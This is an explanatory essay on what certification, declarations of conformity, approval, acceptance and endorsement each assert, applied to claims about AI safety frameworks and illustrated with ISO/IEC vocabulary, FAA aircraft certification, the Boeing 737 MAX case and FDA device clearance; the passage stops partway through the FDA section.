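# Certification, conformity claims and endorsement: what may be said of an AI safety framework

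## What do certification, a declaration of conformity and an endorsement each assert?

A conformity claim is a statement that something meets written requirements. The invented claim "Our AI safety framework meets international standards" could mean at least four things. The company may have compared its framework with some standards and reached its own conclusion. An independent body may have made the comparison and issued a certificate. A regulator may have examined the framework and used its legal powers to allow the company to go ahead with something. Or a government institute may have spoken well of the framework, possibly without comparing it with any standard. These acts are called declaration, certification, approval and endorsement, respectively, but the invented claim uses none of these terms.

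An AI safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, while California's Senate Bill 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework". Much of a framework consists of promises about what the developer will do later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these documents. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (helping a novice to make a known biological weapon, for example) at which the developer promises stronger protection. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven deal with the security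 of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Fewer include the more demanding commitments. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven express an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

### From an object to an attestation

Certifiers and many regulators take their vocabulary from *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. The two standards bodies reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2025, so it is current. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. An assessment that finds the requirements unmet still counts as a conformity assessment.

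The object is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's examples include products, processes, systems, data, designs, persons, organisations and claims. The object could be a safety framework, considered as a document, or a company's procedure for running evaluations, its management system or one particular model. Evidence about one of these is not automatically evidence about another.

A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, such as one in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. It can be detailed or general, and the definition allows a company to write its own, but there has to be a requirement. ISO 26000, ISO's standard on social responsibility, offers only guidance. *It's crystal clear* (2010), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, explains that the standard therefore contains no requirements against which anyone could audit and certify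 an organisation. A company may follow ISO 26000, but it cannot meaningfully claim to hold a certificate of conformity to it.

Requirements can also be too narrow to support the conclusion a reader draws. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a coffee pot. The claim "this pot meets the cord standard" may be true, but it isn't enough to give confidence that the pot is electrically safe, because the standard doesn't cover the heating element.

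Next, somebody gathers evidence. Testing determines one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. An inspection is an examination that sometimes involves a good deal of professional judgement, and an audit collects information to establish how far the object fulfils the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps note that neither testing nor inspection includes an attestation, though either can supply the basis for one. If a laboratory reports that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, that is a test result, and somebody still has to decide whether 98 is enough to meet the requirement.

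ISO/IEC divide what remains into three steps:

1. **Review.** Somebody considers whether the evidence-gathering was suitable, adequate and effective, and what its results imply about the requirements.
2. **Decision.** On the strength of the review, somebody concludes that the evidence does or does not demonstrate fulfilment.
3. **Attestation.** If the decision is favourable, somebody issues a statement to that effect, a "statement of conformity".

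According to a note to the definition of attestation, the statement conveys an assurance that "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". The words "of itself" leave room for a contract or statute to attach consequences to the statement, and many do.

An attestation also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and it can lapse. The issuing body may repeat its checks (surveillance), restrict the statement for a time (suspension) or revoke it (withdrawal). These limits matter especially for AI frameworks, because every framework in METR's comparison provides for its own revision, and a statement of conformity about version 2 of a policy does not cover version 3.

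ISO/IEC distinguish two ways of confirming a claim: verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor could verify the claim "We tested the model before release." The claim "We will stop development if our safeguards fall short" concerns the future, so an assessor today could confirm at most that it is plausible. A framework contains both kinds of claim, often on the same page, and the phrase "independently verified" is accurate only for the first kind.

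The standard does not define "conformity" or address "compliance". In a 2019 draft, ISO/IEC explained that the definition of conformity assessment does not need the word "conformity" because it refers instead to fulfilment of specified requirements. According to the draft, English speakers use "compliance" for the action of doing what is required, so an organisation complies by making something conform or by fulfilling a regulatory requirement.

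### First, second and third parties

The same steps can produce a declaration or a certificate. What separates them is who carries the steps out.

A first party is the person or organisation that provides the object, or that is the object. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. ISO/IEC also count an external body's work as first-party if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control, as a consultant does when carrying out a company's internal audits. A company that cites "outside experts" may therefore be citing first-party work.

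A declaration is a first-party attestation. Certification is a third-party attestation, other than accreditation, about any object. Accreditation is a third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body (a certifier, a laboratory, an inspection body) is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks.

A declaration and a certificate can assert the same thing, that an object fulfils specified requirements. They may even rest on the same test reports, since a supplier can commission outside testing and then declare conformity itself. They differ in who decided that the object conforms and is responsible for that decision. Carnahan and Phelps think that certification may give more confidence, because the certifier has to decide impartially and free of commercial pressure. They write that suppliers' declarations generally suffice where nonconformity would do little harm, where suitable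 penalties exist, or where somebody can pull bad products from the market. It is not obvious that any of these conditions holds for severe risks from AI, which is some reason to want more than a declaration there. But the certifier's independence does not improve the requirements, so a reader could well learn more from a careful declaration against a demanding standard than from a certificate against a weak one.

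By definition, a declaration of conformity follows a review and a decision. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17050, governs what a formal declaration and its supporting documents must contain. A claim that a marketing department writes without such a review is not a declaration in this sense, even if it is true.

Some companies use a hybrid term, "self-certified". The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), until recently the international association for the bodies that oversee certifiers, rejected the term in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), which addressed companies that "certified" their own conformity to ISO 9001, the quality management standard. The IAF argued that a real certificate has to come from an independent, accredited certification body after an assessment. The ISO/IEC definition requires independence but not accreditation, and ISO's *How to become a certification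 body* lets each certifier decide whether to seek accreditation. A certificate from an unaccredited body is therefore still a certificate, but the reader has no accreditor's assurance that the certifier is competent.

ISO/IEC class regulators that implement consumer-protection laws as second parties, because they represent the interests of users, and say that no term exists for second-party attestation. Under these definitions, such a regulator cannot "certify" anything. Ordinary usage is looser. Carnahan and Phelps describe federal, state and local "certification programs", from meat inspection to amusement rides, and aviation law uses "certificate" for the regulator's own decisions. The word "certified" alone therefore doesn't show whether a private firm or a public authority backs the claim.

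### Who accredits the certifiers

ISO writes standards. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* states that ISO neither certifies anyone nor accredits those who do. "ISO certified" can only mean that some other body issued a certificate against an ISO standard, and a reader needs to know which body and which standard.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, do the accrediting. In the European Union, each member state formally recognises its own, as described in *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies make a first-party attestation that they comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for their own work. Their peers, rather than a higher body, then evaluate them against it, and those that pass can sign an arrangement under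 which members recognise one another's accreditations.

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran those arrangements: the IAF for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for testing, calibration and inspection. The IAF ceased operating on 1 January 2026. On the same day, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over the work of both, as it set out in a letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Global ACI brings together accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

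Existing accreditations keep their recognition. The IAF and ILAC still exist legally, mainly to protect their marks, which accreditors may keep using until about 1 January 2029. A certificate bearing the old IAF mark can therefore still be valid, but a new claim that "the IAF recognises our certifier" would refer to a body that no longer operates.

Global ACI also offers regulators a model clause for their rules. It calls for results from bodies that a signatory of the new arrangement has accredited "for the relevant standard and scope". That qualification matters because an accreditation to certify food safety systems is no evidence that the same firm can judge how a company manages AI.

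### Permission, acceptance, listing, signature and praise

Other acts can lie behind the opening sentence without being attestations at all. The following table sets them beside the ones above.

| Act | Who acts | What somebody has assessed | What follows in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | The supplier | The object, against stated requirements | Nothing by itself; a law or contract may demand one |
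| Certification | An independent body | The object, within the certificate's scope | Nothing by itself; a law may make it a condition of sale |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | The certifier or laboratory, but not its clients' products | Nothing by itself; a law may admit only accredited bodies |
| Regulatory approval | A public authority | Fulfilment of requirements, or only completion of a procedure | Permission, within stated conditions |
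| Acceptance | An authority or other user of the result | Often only whether another body's result, or a submitted document, will serve | The result or document may serve its purpose; the product may still need approval |
| Registration or listing | Whoever keeps the list | Depends on the list; possibly just that the entry is complete | May discharge a duty to register |
| Membership or signature | The organisation that joins or signs | Possibly nothing | Depends on the code; a voluntary one records a promise |
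| Endorsement | Anyone | Possibly nothing | Normally nothing |

Approval differs in kind from certification. Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines approval as permission to market or use a product or process for stated purposes or under stated conditions. Such permission is either in force or not, whereas a certificate reports a finding, which can be right or wrong. The entry adds that approval can rest on fulfilled requirements or on completed procedures, so a product can be approved without anyone having measured it against a technical standard.

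A third-party certifier has no power to grant such permission, but the two acts become linked when regulators rely on private certifiers. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires radio transmitters to be certified by private bodies that it has approved. The certifier issues the certificate, but an FCC rule is what makes that certificate a condition of entering the market. Without that rule, the certificate would only be a private firm's statement about a transmitter. In Europe, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can often gain a legal advantage, the "presumption of conformity", which also comes from legislation. ILNAS notes that conformity assessment in Europe remains voluntary in many cases. A voluntary certificate has no such rule to give it legal effect.

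Acceptance is weaker than approval. The glossary on *Colombia's National Accreditation Body*, the website of the Colombian accreditor ONAC, describes acceptance as the use of a conformity assessment result that another person or body has provided. An authority that accepts a foreign test report, for example, agrees not to require the test again. Regulators also speak of accepting a method or document that a company has submitted, and aviation authorities formally distinguish what they accept from what they approve. Neither kind of acceptance implies that the authority has approved the product.

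Registration is even weaker evidence of quality, though this depends on the register. Certification bodies publish lists of the organisations they have certified, so a place on such a list implies an assessment. If anyone can join a register by filling in a form, being on it does not imply an assessment.

A company that signs a code promises to follow it, but the signature does not show that it has done so. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, though all twenty companies could truthfully say "We have signed the Seoul commitments." Membership of an assessment scheme does not show that a company has passed an assessment either, because ISO/IEC defines a member as someone involved in developing, revising or approving the scheme's rules.

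Endorsement, finally, is an expression of support or recommendation. It may follow a thorough assessment or none. Public bodies are wary of giving it by accident: NIST prefaces the primer by Carnahan and Phelps with a notice that naming a commercial product implies neither recommendation nor endorsement, nor that the product is the best available. (The word also has a technical use that can mislead. European standards bodies "endorse" an international standard when they adopt its text, which has nothing to do with anybody's product.)

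Under these definitions, a regulator can approve something without endorsing it. The office that issues a driving licence permits a person to drive but does not recommend that anyone ride with them. An authority might permit the release of an AI model because the developer met every condition in the statute, even if the authority's officials thought the conditions too lax or a rival model safer. A public body can also support a product that doesn't need its permission. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives its ENERGY STAR label to efficient products after independent certification, but the programme is voluntary and products can be sold without the label.

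### The five parts of a claim

Each of these claims has five parts: who makes it, what object it covers, which requirements it refers to, what evidence supports it and what legal effect it has. The statement "Our AI safety framework meets international standards" is vague on nearly all of them.

The word "our" shows that the company is speaking, and until it names somebody else, the reader has only its word. The sentence is a declaration of conformity only if a review and a decision preceded it, and outsiders can't see whether they did. Two companies could print identical words, one after months of documented comparison and the other without any review.

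The object of the claim is ambiguous, because "framework" may mean the document or the company's conduct under it. A document can contain every element that a standard requires while the staff ignore it. A reader may also want to know whether the models are safe, but that is a separate question, and the claim doesn't mention the models.

The phrase "international standards" does not identify the requirements by standard, edition or clause, so nobody can check the claim as worded, including people inside the company. If the standard is a guidance document like ISO 26000, it contains no requirements to check against. If it is a management system standard, its requirements concern how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews its work, and an auditor could find them all fulfilled without testing any models.

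The sentence offers no evidence either. There may be an audit report behind it, or a table that an employee filled in, and the reader cannot tell how old it is or which version of the framework it covers. The legal effect is nil on the face of it, because even a proper attestation gives no legal guarantee of itself. (A false claim may still get the company into trouble, but that is an effect of the law on misleading statements.)

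Three more invented sentences fill in the parts differently. In "Certifier C audited our management system in May and certified it against standard S", an outsider makes the judgement, and it covers a management system rather than the whole framework. "Regulator R has approved model M for use in hospitals" is about permission to use a model and leaves open what R examined. "Institute I welcomes our framework" involves no requirements. Any one of the three could be true while the other two were false.

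## How does aviation separate what is approved, accepted and declared?

Aviation regulators use declarations, acceptances and approvals, often for the same aircraft, and give each a different legal effect. They are easiest to tell apart by the records that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires at each step, which show who judged what.

### From the applicant's showing to the FAA's finding

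A new aircraft design normally needs a type certificate. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* requires the FAA to issue one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the regulations.

Certification starts from a list of requirements called the certification basis. Under part 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, these are normally the airworthiness regulations in force on the date of the application. If a design has a novel feature that those regulations don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. An application for an airliner stays open for five years and most others for three, and an applicant who takes longer may have to meet newer rules. Two certified aircraft may therefore have met quite different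 requirements.

The applicant, not the FAA, carries out most of the inspections and tests. Some compare the design with the regulations. Others compare the physical aircraft with the design, because testing a wrongly built prototype would show nothing about the design. The applicant therefore submits a statement of conformity under section 21.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations for each aircraft or part it presents to the FAA for testing. Aviation usage is stricter than the ISO/IEC vocabulary in that an article *conforms* to its design, while a design *complies* with the regulations.

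Section 21.20 then requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement and to provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA's *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011), an advisory circular that the FAA still lists as active, explains how to do both. The applicant can keep a "compliance listing", which identifies the design data by date and revision and lists every requirement with its amendment level. For each requirement, it records how the applicant shows compliance (for example, by analysis, a flight test or similarity to an older design) and where the supporting data are.

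The signed statement begins, "I certify that we have complied with all applicable requirements". It then identifies the certification basis and the plan or listing that contains the methods. The applicant must sign it after finishing all the compliance work and before the FAA issues the certificate. The signatory must have authority over the project and legally represent the applicant. The circular warned that section 21.2, a rule on falsification, covered the statement. That section is now empty in a recent text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, but lying to a federal agency is still a crime under general US law.

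This statement is a first-party declaration, and the FAA still has to make its own finding. Under section 21.21, it examines the design and, after all tests and inspections, decides whether the design meets the requirements. It may also find that other factors compensate for an unmet airworthiness provision by giving an equivalent level of safety, so a type certificate does not always mean that the aircraft meets every provision. The FAA must separately find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, which matters because a design could satisfy every written rule and still be dangerous.

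The FAA doesn't do all of this with its own staff. It appoints individual designees, and it authorises organisations, often the manufacturers themselves, to act for it under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A designee who approves a test report acts as the FAA's representative, even if a manufacturer pays their salary. The FAA therefore does not let designees or members of an ODA unit sign the applicant's certifying statement, because making that statement is not an FAA function. One company may employ both the person who declares compliance and the person who makes the compliance finding for the FAA. The separation is between roles, and it depends on the people who make findings for the FAA telling it what they know.

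### Three certificates for three objects

A type certificate covers a product's "type design", which consists of the drawings, specifications, materials and processes that define the product. The FAA's finding is about that design, as tested on a few examples.

A production certificate covers an organisation's ability to build copies. The applicant must maintain a quality system that controls suppliers, manufacturing processes, test equipment and nonconforming parts, and submit the manual describing that system to the FAA for approval. The certificate comes with a list of the models the holder may build. The holder cannot transfer the certificate to another company.

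An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and attests that it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The certificate passes to the new owner when the aircraft is sold, and it generally stays in effect only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules.

The certificates rely on one another, so a mistake at one level can go unnoticed at the next. A manufacturer with only a type certificate has to supply a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA has to inspect the aircraft. A manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", because the FAA relies on its confidence in the factory instead of having to check every aircraft. The FAA may still inspect an aircraft.

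In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. The approved design included the bolts, but the type certificate was no evidence that the factory had fitted them, and the airworthiness certificate was wrong about the aircraft's conformity to that design.

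These correspond roughly to a model's design and training, an AI company's process for building and releasing models, and the particular version running today.

### "Acceptable to", "accepted by" and "approved"

Many FAA rules concern manuals, procedures and methods rather than aircraft. For these, the FAA uses three terms that sound nearly interchangeable: "acceptable to", "accepted by" and "approved". The FAA's *Meaning of the Terms "Acceptable to" and "Accepted by"* (2017), Notice N 8900.444, acknowledged that inconsistent use in the agency's own guidance had caused confusion. It defined the two phrases in its title but did not define "approved".

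The FAA cancelled the notice on 28 November 2018, its planned expiry date, and moved its substance into Order 8900.1, the handbook for the FAA's inspectors. The version in the FAA's *General Technical Administrative* (2020) slightly rewords the notice's definitions and adds one for "approved". The current revision of the order is now the right source to cite instead of the notice.

A procedure that must be "acceptable to the FAA" normally needs no FAA assessment before use. The person using it must be able to cite a standard, a manufacturer's manual or some other reasonable basis for it, and the FAA may later decide that it was not acceptable. The order gives the example of a mechanic who tightens bolts by feel. This is unacceptable even if the FAA has never examined the practice, because the industry uses calibrated torque wrenches.

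"Accepted by the FAA" means that someone submitted the item for review before using it, and that the FAA found that it meets the applicable criteria and has no objection. Receiving a submission does not count as accepting it. But the order also allows the FAA to accept a proposal by taking no action, while warning inspectors that an applicant who hears nothing "may wrongly assume" tacit acceptance. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the FAA chose not to respond or never read the submission, so an acceptance without a letter is weak evidence for a public claim.

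"Approved" requires an affirmative act by the FAA, or by someone with its delegated authority, in the form of a letter, stamp or other official document. The definition also covers approvals under agreements with other countries. Approval means that the assessment is complete and that the FAA authorises use of the item. Both acceptance and approval can be conditional.

Professionals still mix up the phrases. An article in Avionics News (2022), a trade magazine, traced "bad habits" at repair stations to how they first get certified. A station has to submit its manuals for review to get its certificate, and then keeps submitting them for as long as it operates. Many of the manuals use the words "accepted by".

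The distinction also applies to AI. A developer that calls its safety framework "acceptable to regulators" would, in the FAA's sense, be predicting their judgement. If it instead wrote "accepted by regulator R", it would be reporting a judgement R had made, and a reader could ask for R's acceptance letter.

### Accepting a method without approving an aircraft

A regulator can also accept an applicant's proposed way of showing compliance. Since a revision at the end of 2016, the FAA's part 23 rules for small aeroplanes have mostly stated safety objectives and left detailed design requirements to other documents, especially standards that engineers and companies write together in bodies such as ASTM International. Section 23.2010 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Accepted means of compliance*, requires applicants to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted.

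An advisory circular from the FAA (2017) describes such a means as a detailed design standard that, if met, accomplishes the safety intent of a regulation. When the FAA accepts an ASTM standard, it judges that a suitable aeroplane built to the standard would satisfy the rule, but not that any particular aeroplane meets the standard. The acceptance applies only where the standard is appropriate for the aeroplane or technology in question. A standard written for conventional controls might not suit an aircraft that steers by varying the speed of many electric motors.

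Applicants can propose their own means of compliance. If a proposal raises a significant issue during type certification, FAA staff must use an "issue paper" under the FAA's *Order 8100.20*. This is a document used to record a significant technical question and work towards resolving it. The result may remain private, since the FAA does not give one applicant's method to third parties without permission.

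The FAA's *Means of Compliance Considerations*, a draft circular, states that the agency approves data, not analytical techniques. The FAA therefore keeps no list of approved computer codes, and an applicant that uses a well-established technique still has to show that its result is valid. The circular also warns, based on service history, that data from a previously approved design may not fit a later design with, for example, differently routed flight controls, and that reusing the data can contribute to a catastrophe. The FAA therefore expects applicants to show that old data are valid for the new design. An AI developer that reuses a safety evaluation from its previous model faces the same question of whether the evaluation is valid for the new one, even if an outside expert endorsed it at the time.

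(The terms themselves are unstable. In the 2017 circular a "means" is a design standard and a "method" is a test or analysis. The draft circular uses "means" for a test or analysis. A claim that "the FAA accepted our means of compliance" should therefore describe the thing accepted.)

This example follows an invented company through a part 23 project. The FAA supplies wording only for the applicant's certifying statement, so the sentences in the middle column are ones the record would support.

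| Stage | A supportable sentence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA accepts the methods in the certification plan | "The FAA has accepted standard S as a means of complying with rule Q for our model M project." | Whether M meets S |
| The company presents a prototype for testing | "We have stated to the FAA that prototype 1 conforms to its design data." | Whether the design complies with the rules |
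| A designee approves one test report | "An FAA designee has approved our report on rule Q." | All the other rules |
| The company signs the final statement | "We have certified to the FAA that M complies with its certification basis; the FAA has not yet issued a type certificate." | The FAA's final finding |
| The FAA issues the type certificate | "The FAA has issued type certificate T for model M." | Whether the factory builds M correctly, and whether a given aircraft is fit to fly |

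The acceptance in the first row is the most tempting to advertise. "FAA accepts plan for model M" does describe progress towards approval, in a sense, but a company could obtain that acceptance for an aeroplane that later fails every test in the plan.

### Regimes that rest on the maker's declaration

For some lower-risk products, the regulator relies mainly on the manufacturer's own declaration. Light-sport aircraft, which are small and mostly recreational, have no type certificate. Under the FAA's 2004 rule, the manufacturer signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft, identified by serial number, and names the industry consensus standard it used. In the statement, the manufacturer must also declare that it has tested the aircraft on the ground and in flight, will monitor and correct safety problems, and will give the FAA unrestricted access to its facilities on request. The FAA inspects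 the aircraft and issues a special airworthiness certificate if it finds the aircraft in a condition for safe operation.

The FAA decides whether to issue that certificate, but its inspector looks only at the condition of one aircraft. The manufacturer is still the one claiming that the design meets the consensus standard. It would therefore be accurate to say that the aircraft has an FAA airworthiness certificate, but not that the FAA certified the design.

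In July 2025 the FAA published a broader rule, which opened the category to larger and more capable aircraft and put their design and production requirements in a new part 22. With more at stake in each declaration, the rule also regulates who makes the judgement behind it. Section 22.190 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Finding of compliance by trained compliance staff* (2025), requires the aircraft to have been found compliant by individuals trained in determining compliance with the relevant consensus standards. This training makes the judgement more competent, but the section does not require independence from the manufacturer, so the judgement can remain a first-party one.

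For drones, the regulator does more with a declaration. Most drones in the United States have to broadcast their identity and location, a function called remote identification, and manufacturers declare that their products meet the technical requirements. Under section 89.535 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance of a declaration of compliance*, the FAA evaluates each declaration and can ask for more information. If it determines that the submitter has demonstrated compliance, it notifies the submitter that it has accepted the declaration. "Accepted" here means that the FAA has found compliance to be demonstrated, which is considerably more than not objecting. The acceptance covers only remote identification, so a drone with an accepted declaration could still have a dangerous battery.

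The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had a comparable route for simple aircraft since August 2023. The designer of an aeroplane with no more than two seats, a maximum take-off mass of 1,200 kg or less and no jet engine can submit a declaration of design compliance instead of applying for a type certificate. EASA makes limited checks, including a physical inspection, before it registers the declaration, and the aircraft qualifies for a restricted certificate of airworthiness rather than a standard one. The designer can truthfully say that EASA has registered its declaration. It cannot say that EASA has certified its design, because the purpose of the route is to do without that decision. (US carmakers go further still and certify their own vehicles without any prior government finding.)

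Under these regimes, the law sets who must sign, what the statement must contain and which standard applies, and the regulator can demand the evidence or withdraw the privilege. A reader who trusts a light-sport manufacturer's statement is partly trusting these legal controls, which voluntary corporate claims usually lack.

### Safety management systems, the nearest relative of an AI safety framework

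An AI safety framework describes how an organisation will handle risk, so it resembles aviation's safety management system (SMS) more closely than it resembles any of the certificates above. Part 5 of the same federal regulations governs the SMS, which has four components: adopting a safety policy and naming an accountable executive; identifying hazards and controlling their risks; monitoring whether the controls work; and training staff and communicating about safety. An AI framework with capability thresholds, safeguards, accountability and a procedure for revision has much in common with an SMS, although an SMS has no direct equivalent of thresholds for what a model can do.

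US airlines have needed a safety management system (SMS) since 2018. In April 2024 the FAA extended the duty to charter operators, air-tour operators and many aircraft manufacturers. Part 21 now requires most production certificate applicants and holders to meet the applicable SMS requirements in part 5.

The form of the official judgement varies. Part 5 originally required an airline's SMS to be "acceptable to" the FAA, the weakest of the three phrases above, though the airline also needed approval for its implementation plan. Existing charter and air-tour operators have until May 2027 to develop a system and submit a declaration of compliance, after which FAA inspectors examine the system as part of ordinary oversight. A charter company that has filed its declaration can say that it has declared compliance with part 5, but calling its system an "FAA-approved SMS" would present the company's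 own statement as an official decision.

Organisations that are not required to have a safety management system (SMS), such as repair stations, can join the FAA's voluntary SMS programme. Its highest status, "active conformance", means the FAA recognises that the organisation's SMS meets the programme's standard. FAA staff review the system first, so the status means more than signing a code. The recognition covers only the management system, so it gives a repair station no new permission to do repairs and does not assess any particular repair.

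The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, also runs a private audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors compare an airline's operational management and controls with IATA's standards. IATA requires its members to undergo the audit and keeps a public registry of airlines that have passed, with each entry valid for a limited period. The audit is external to the airline, though an association of airlines owns the standard. Regulators and partner airlines may take the result into account, for instance before a code-sharing agreement, but an airline on the registry still needs an operating licence from its own government.

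An airline's SMS is backed by other official decisions: the aircraft have type and airworthiness certificates, the pilots have licences and the airline has an operating certificate. If the SMS exists mostly on paper, those decisions still help protect passengers. An AI safety framework often has no comparable decisions behind it, which is one reason some people call for an FAA-like regime for AI. The claim "our framework works like an airline's safety management system" may be a fair description of the document, but it is reassuring partly because of those other safeguards, which the AI company may not have.

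### What the Boeing 737 MAX's certificate proved

Even the most demanding of these decisions depends on what the decision-maker knows. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing 737's type certificate. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower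 speeds. The flight manuals did not explain the system to pilots.

The official inquiries found that the FAA had received this information only in pieces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS and had been too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and withheld crucial information, and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It found cases in which Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In 2021 the Transportation Department's Inspector General also found weaknesses in how the FAA managed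 delegation and in its guidance on adding new systems to old designs.

In a January 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS operated. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it too.

The certificate recorded a finding of compliance that the FAA had made on incomplete information, using rules and assumptions (about how quickly pilots would react, for example) that were themselves inadequate. It still had some value, because the FAA and its delegates had examined thousands of pages of evidence, and most of their findings about the aircraft have not been disputed. Rule-breaking and fraud by Boeing do not fully explain how the aircraft came to be certified. The House committee noted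 that both Boeing and the FAA had described the design as compliant, and thought it a serious indictment of the system that a compliant aircraft could crash twice within five months.

The certificate's legal status was also a poor guide to safety. The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 by emergency order, without revoking its type certificate. For the next twenty months, "The FAA has certified the 737 MAX" remained literally true but left out the most important fact, that American airlines were forbidden to carry passengers in it.

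Congress responded in December 2020 with reforms, several of which concern the information on which a finding is based. The U.S. Code now requires an applicant for an airliner's type certificate to submit safety-critical information to the FAA, regardless of any delegation. This includes details of any system that changes the flight path or operates a safety-critical function without a command from the crew. It also includes any bad handling quality that the aircraft needs software to correct, which closely matches the problem that MCAS addressed. The applicant must disclose later changes that would materially alter what it submitted, and the flight manuals must describe such systems and tell crews how to respond to failures.

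A company that knowingly violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who, acting for the company, knowingly makes a false statement about the listed matters. The same reforms gave the FAA more control over company employees who act on its behalf. They also directed it to require safety management systems from manufacturers, which led to the 2024 extension of part 5. In 2019, the FAA had already taken back from Boeing the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. It returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

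These changes make delegates and applicants less likely to withhold a known hazard from the regulator. But a company cannot disclose a hazard it has not recognised, and the penalties for knowing violations do not apply to honest misjudgements, such as a wrong assumption about how pilots will react. To catch such errors, the FAA still needs people who understand the system well enough to question the applicant's analysis. An authority certifying AI models would depend on developers as the FAA depends on applicants if most of its evidence came from evaluations the developers had designed and run.

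## How do other safety regimes mark the same differences?

Most aviation records pass between engineers and officials, who know the vocabulary. Other regulators must consider buyers who see only a word, label or symbol on a package and have no access to the evidence. The five regimes below each use a different method to keep those buyers from mistaking one status for another.

### Medical devices: registered, cleared and approved

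A company that makes medical devices for the American market normally registers its premises with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and lists its products there. The FDA assigns a registration number so that it knows who makes what and where, but it does not judge the products at this stage.

What the FDA requires before a medical device can be sold depends mostly on the device's risk. The agency sorts devices into three classes, from class I (such as elastic bandages) to class III (such as replacement heart valves). Many class II devices need a premarket notification, which the industry calls a 510(k) after a section of the governing act. The company compares its device with one already legally on the market, and if the FDA finds the two "substantially equivalent", it *clears* the new device for sale. Substantial equivalence roughly means that the devices have the same intended use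 and that any technical differences don't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

The FDA reserves the word *approved* for a more demanding route. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a premarket approval application as one for a class III device, and the applicant must supply enough scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective. An FDA rule on intended uses, also in the Code, distinguishes devices "approved, cleared, granted marketing authorization, or exempted from premarket notification".

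A company may not call FDA clearance an approval, though a layperson might reasonably do so, since clearance is an official decision that the FDA can refuse to make. Under section 807.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of substantial equivalence is not an official approval. If a company cites its compliance with the notification rules in a way that "creates an impression of official approval", the claim is misleading and the company has misbranded the device.

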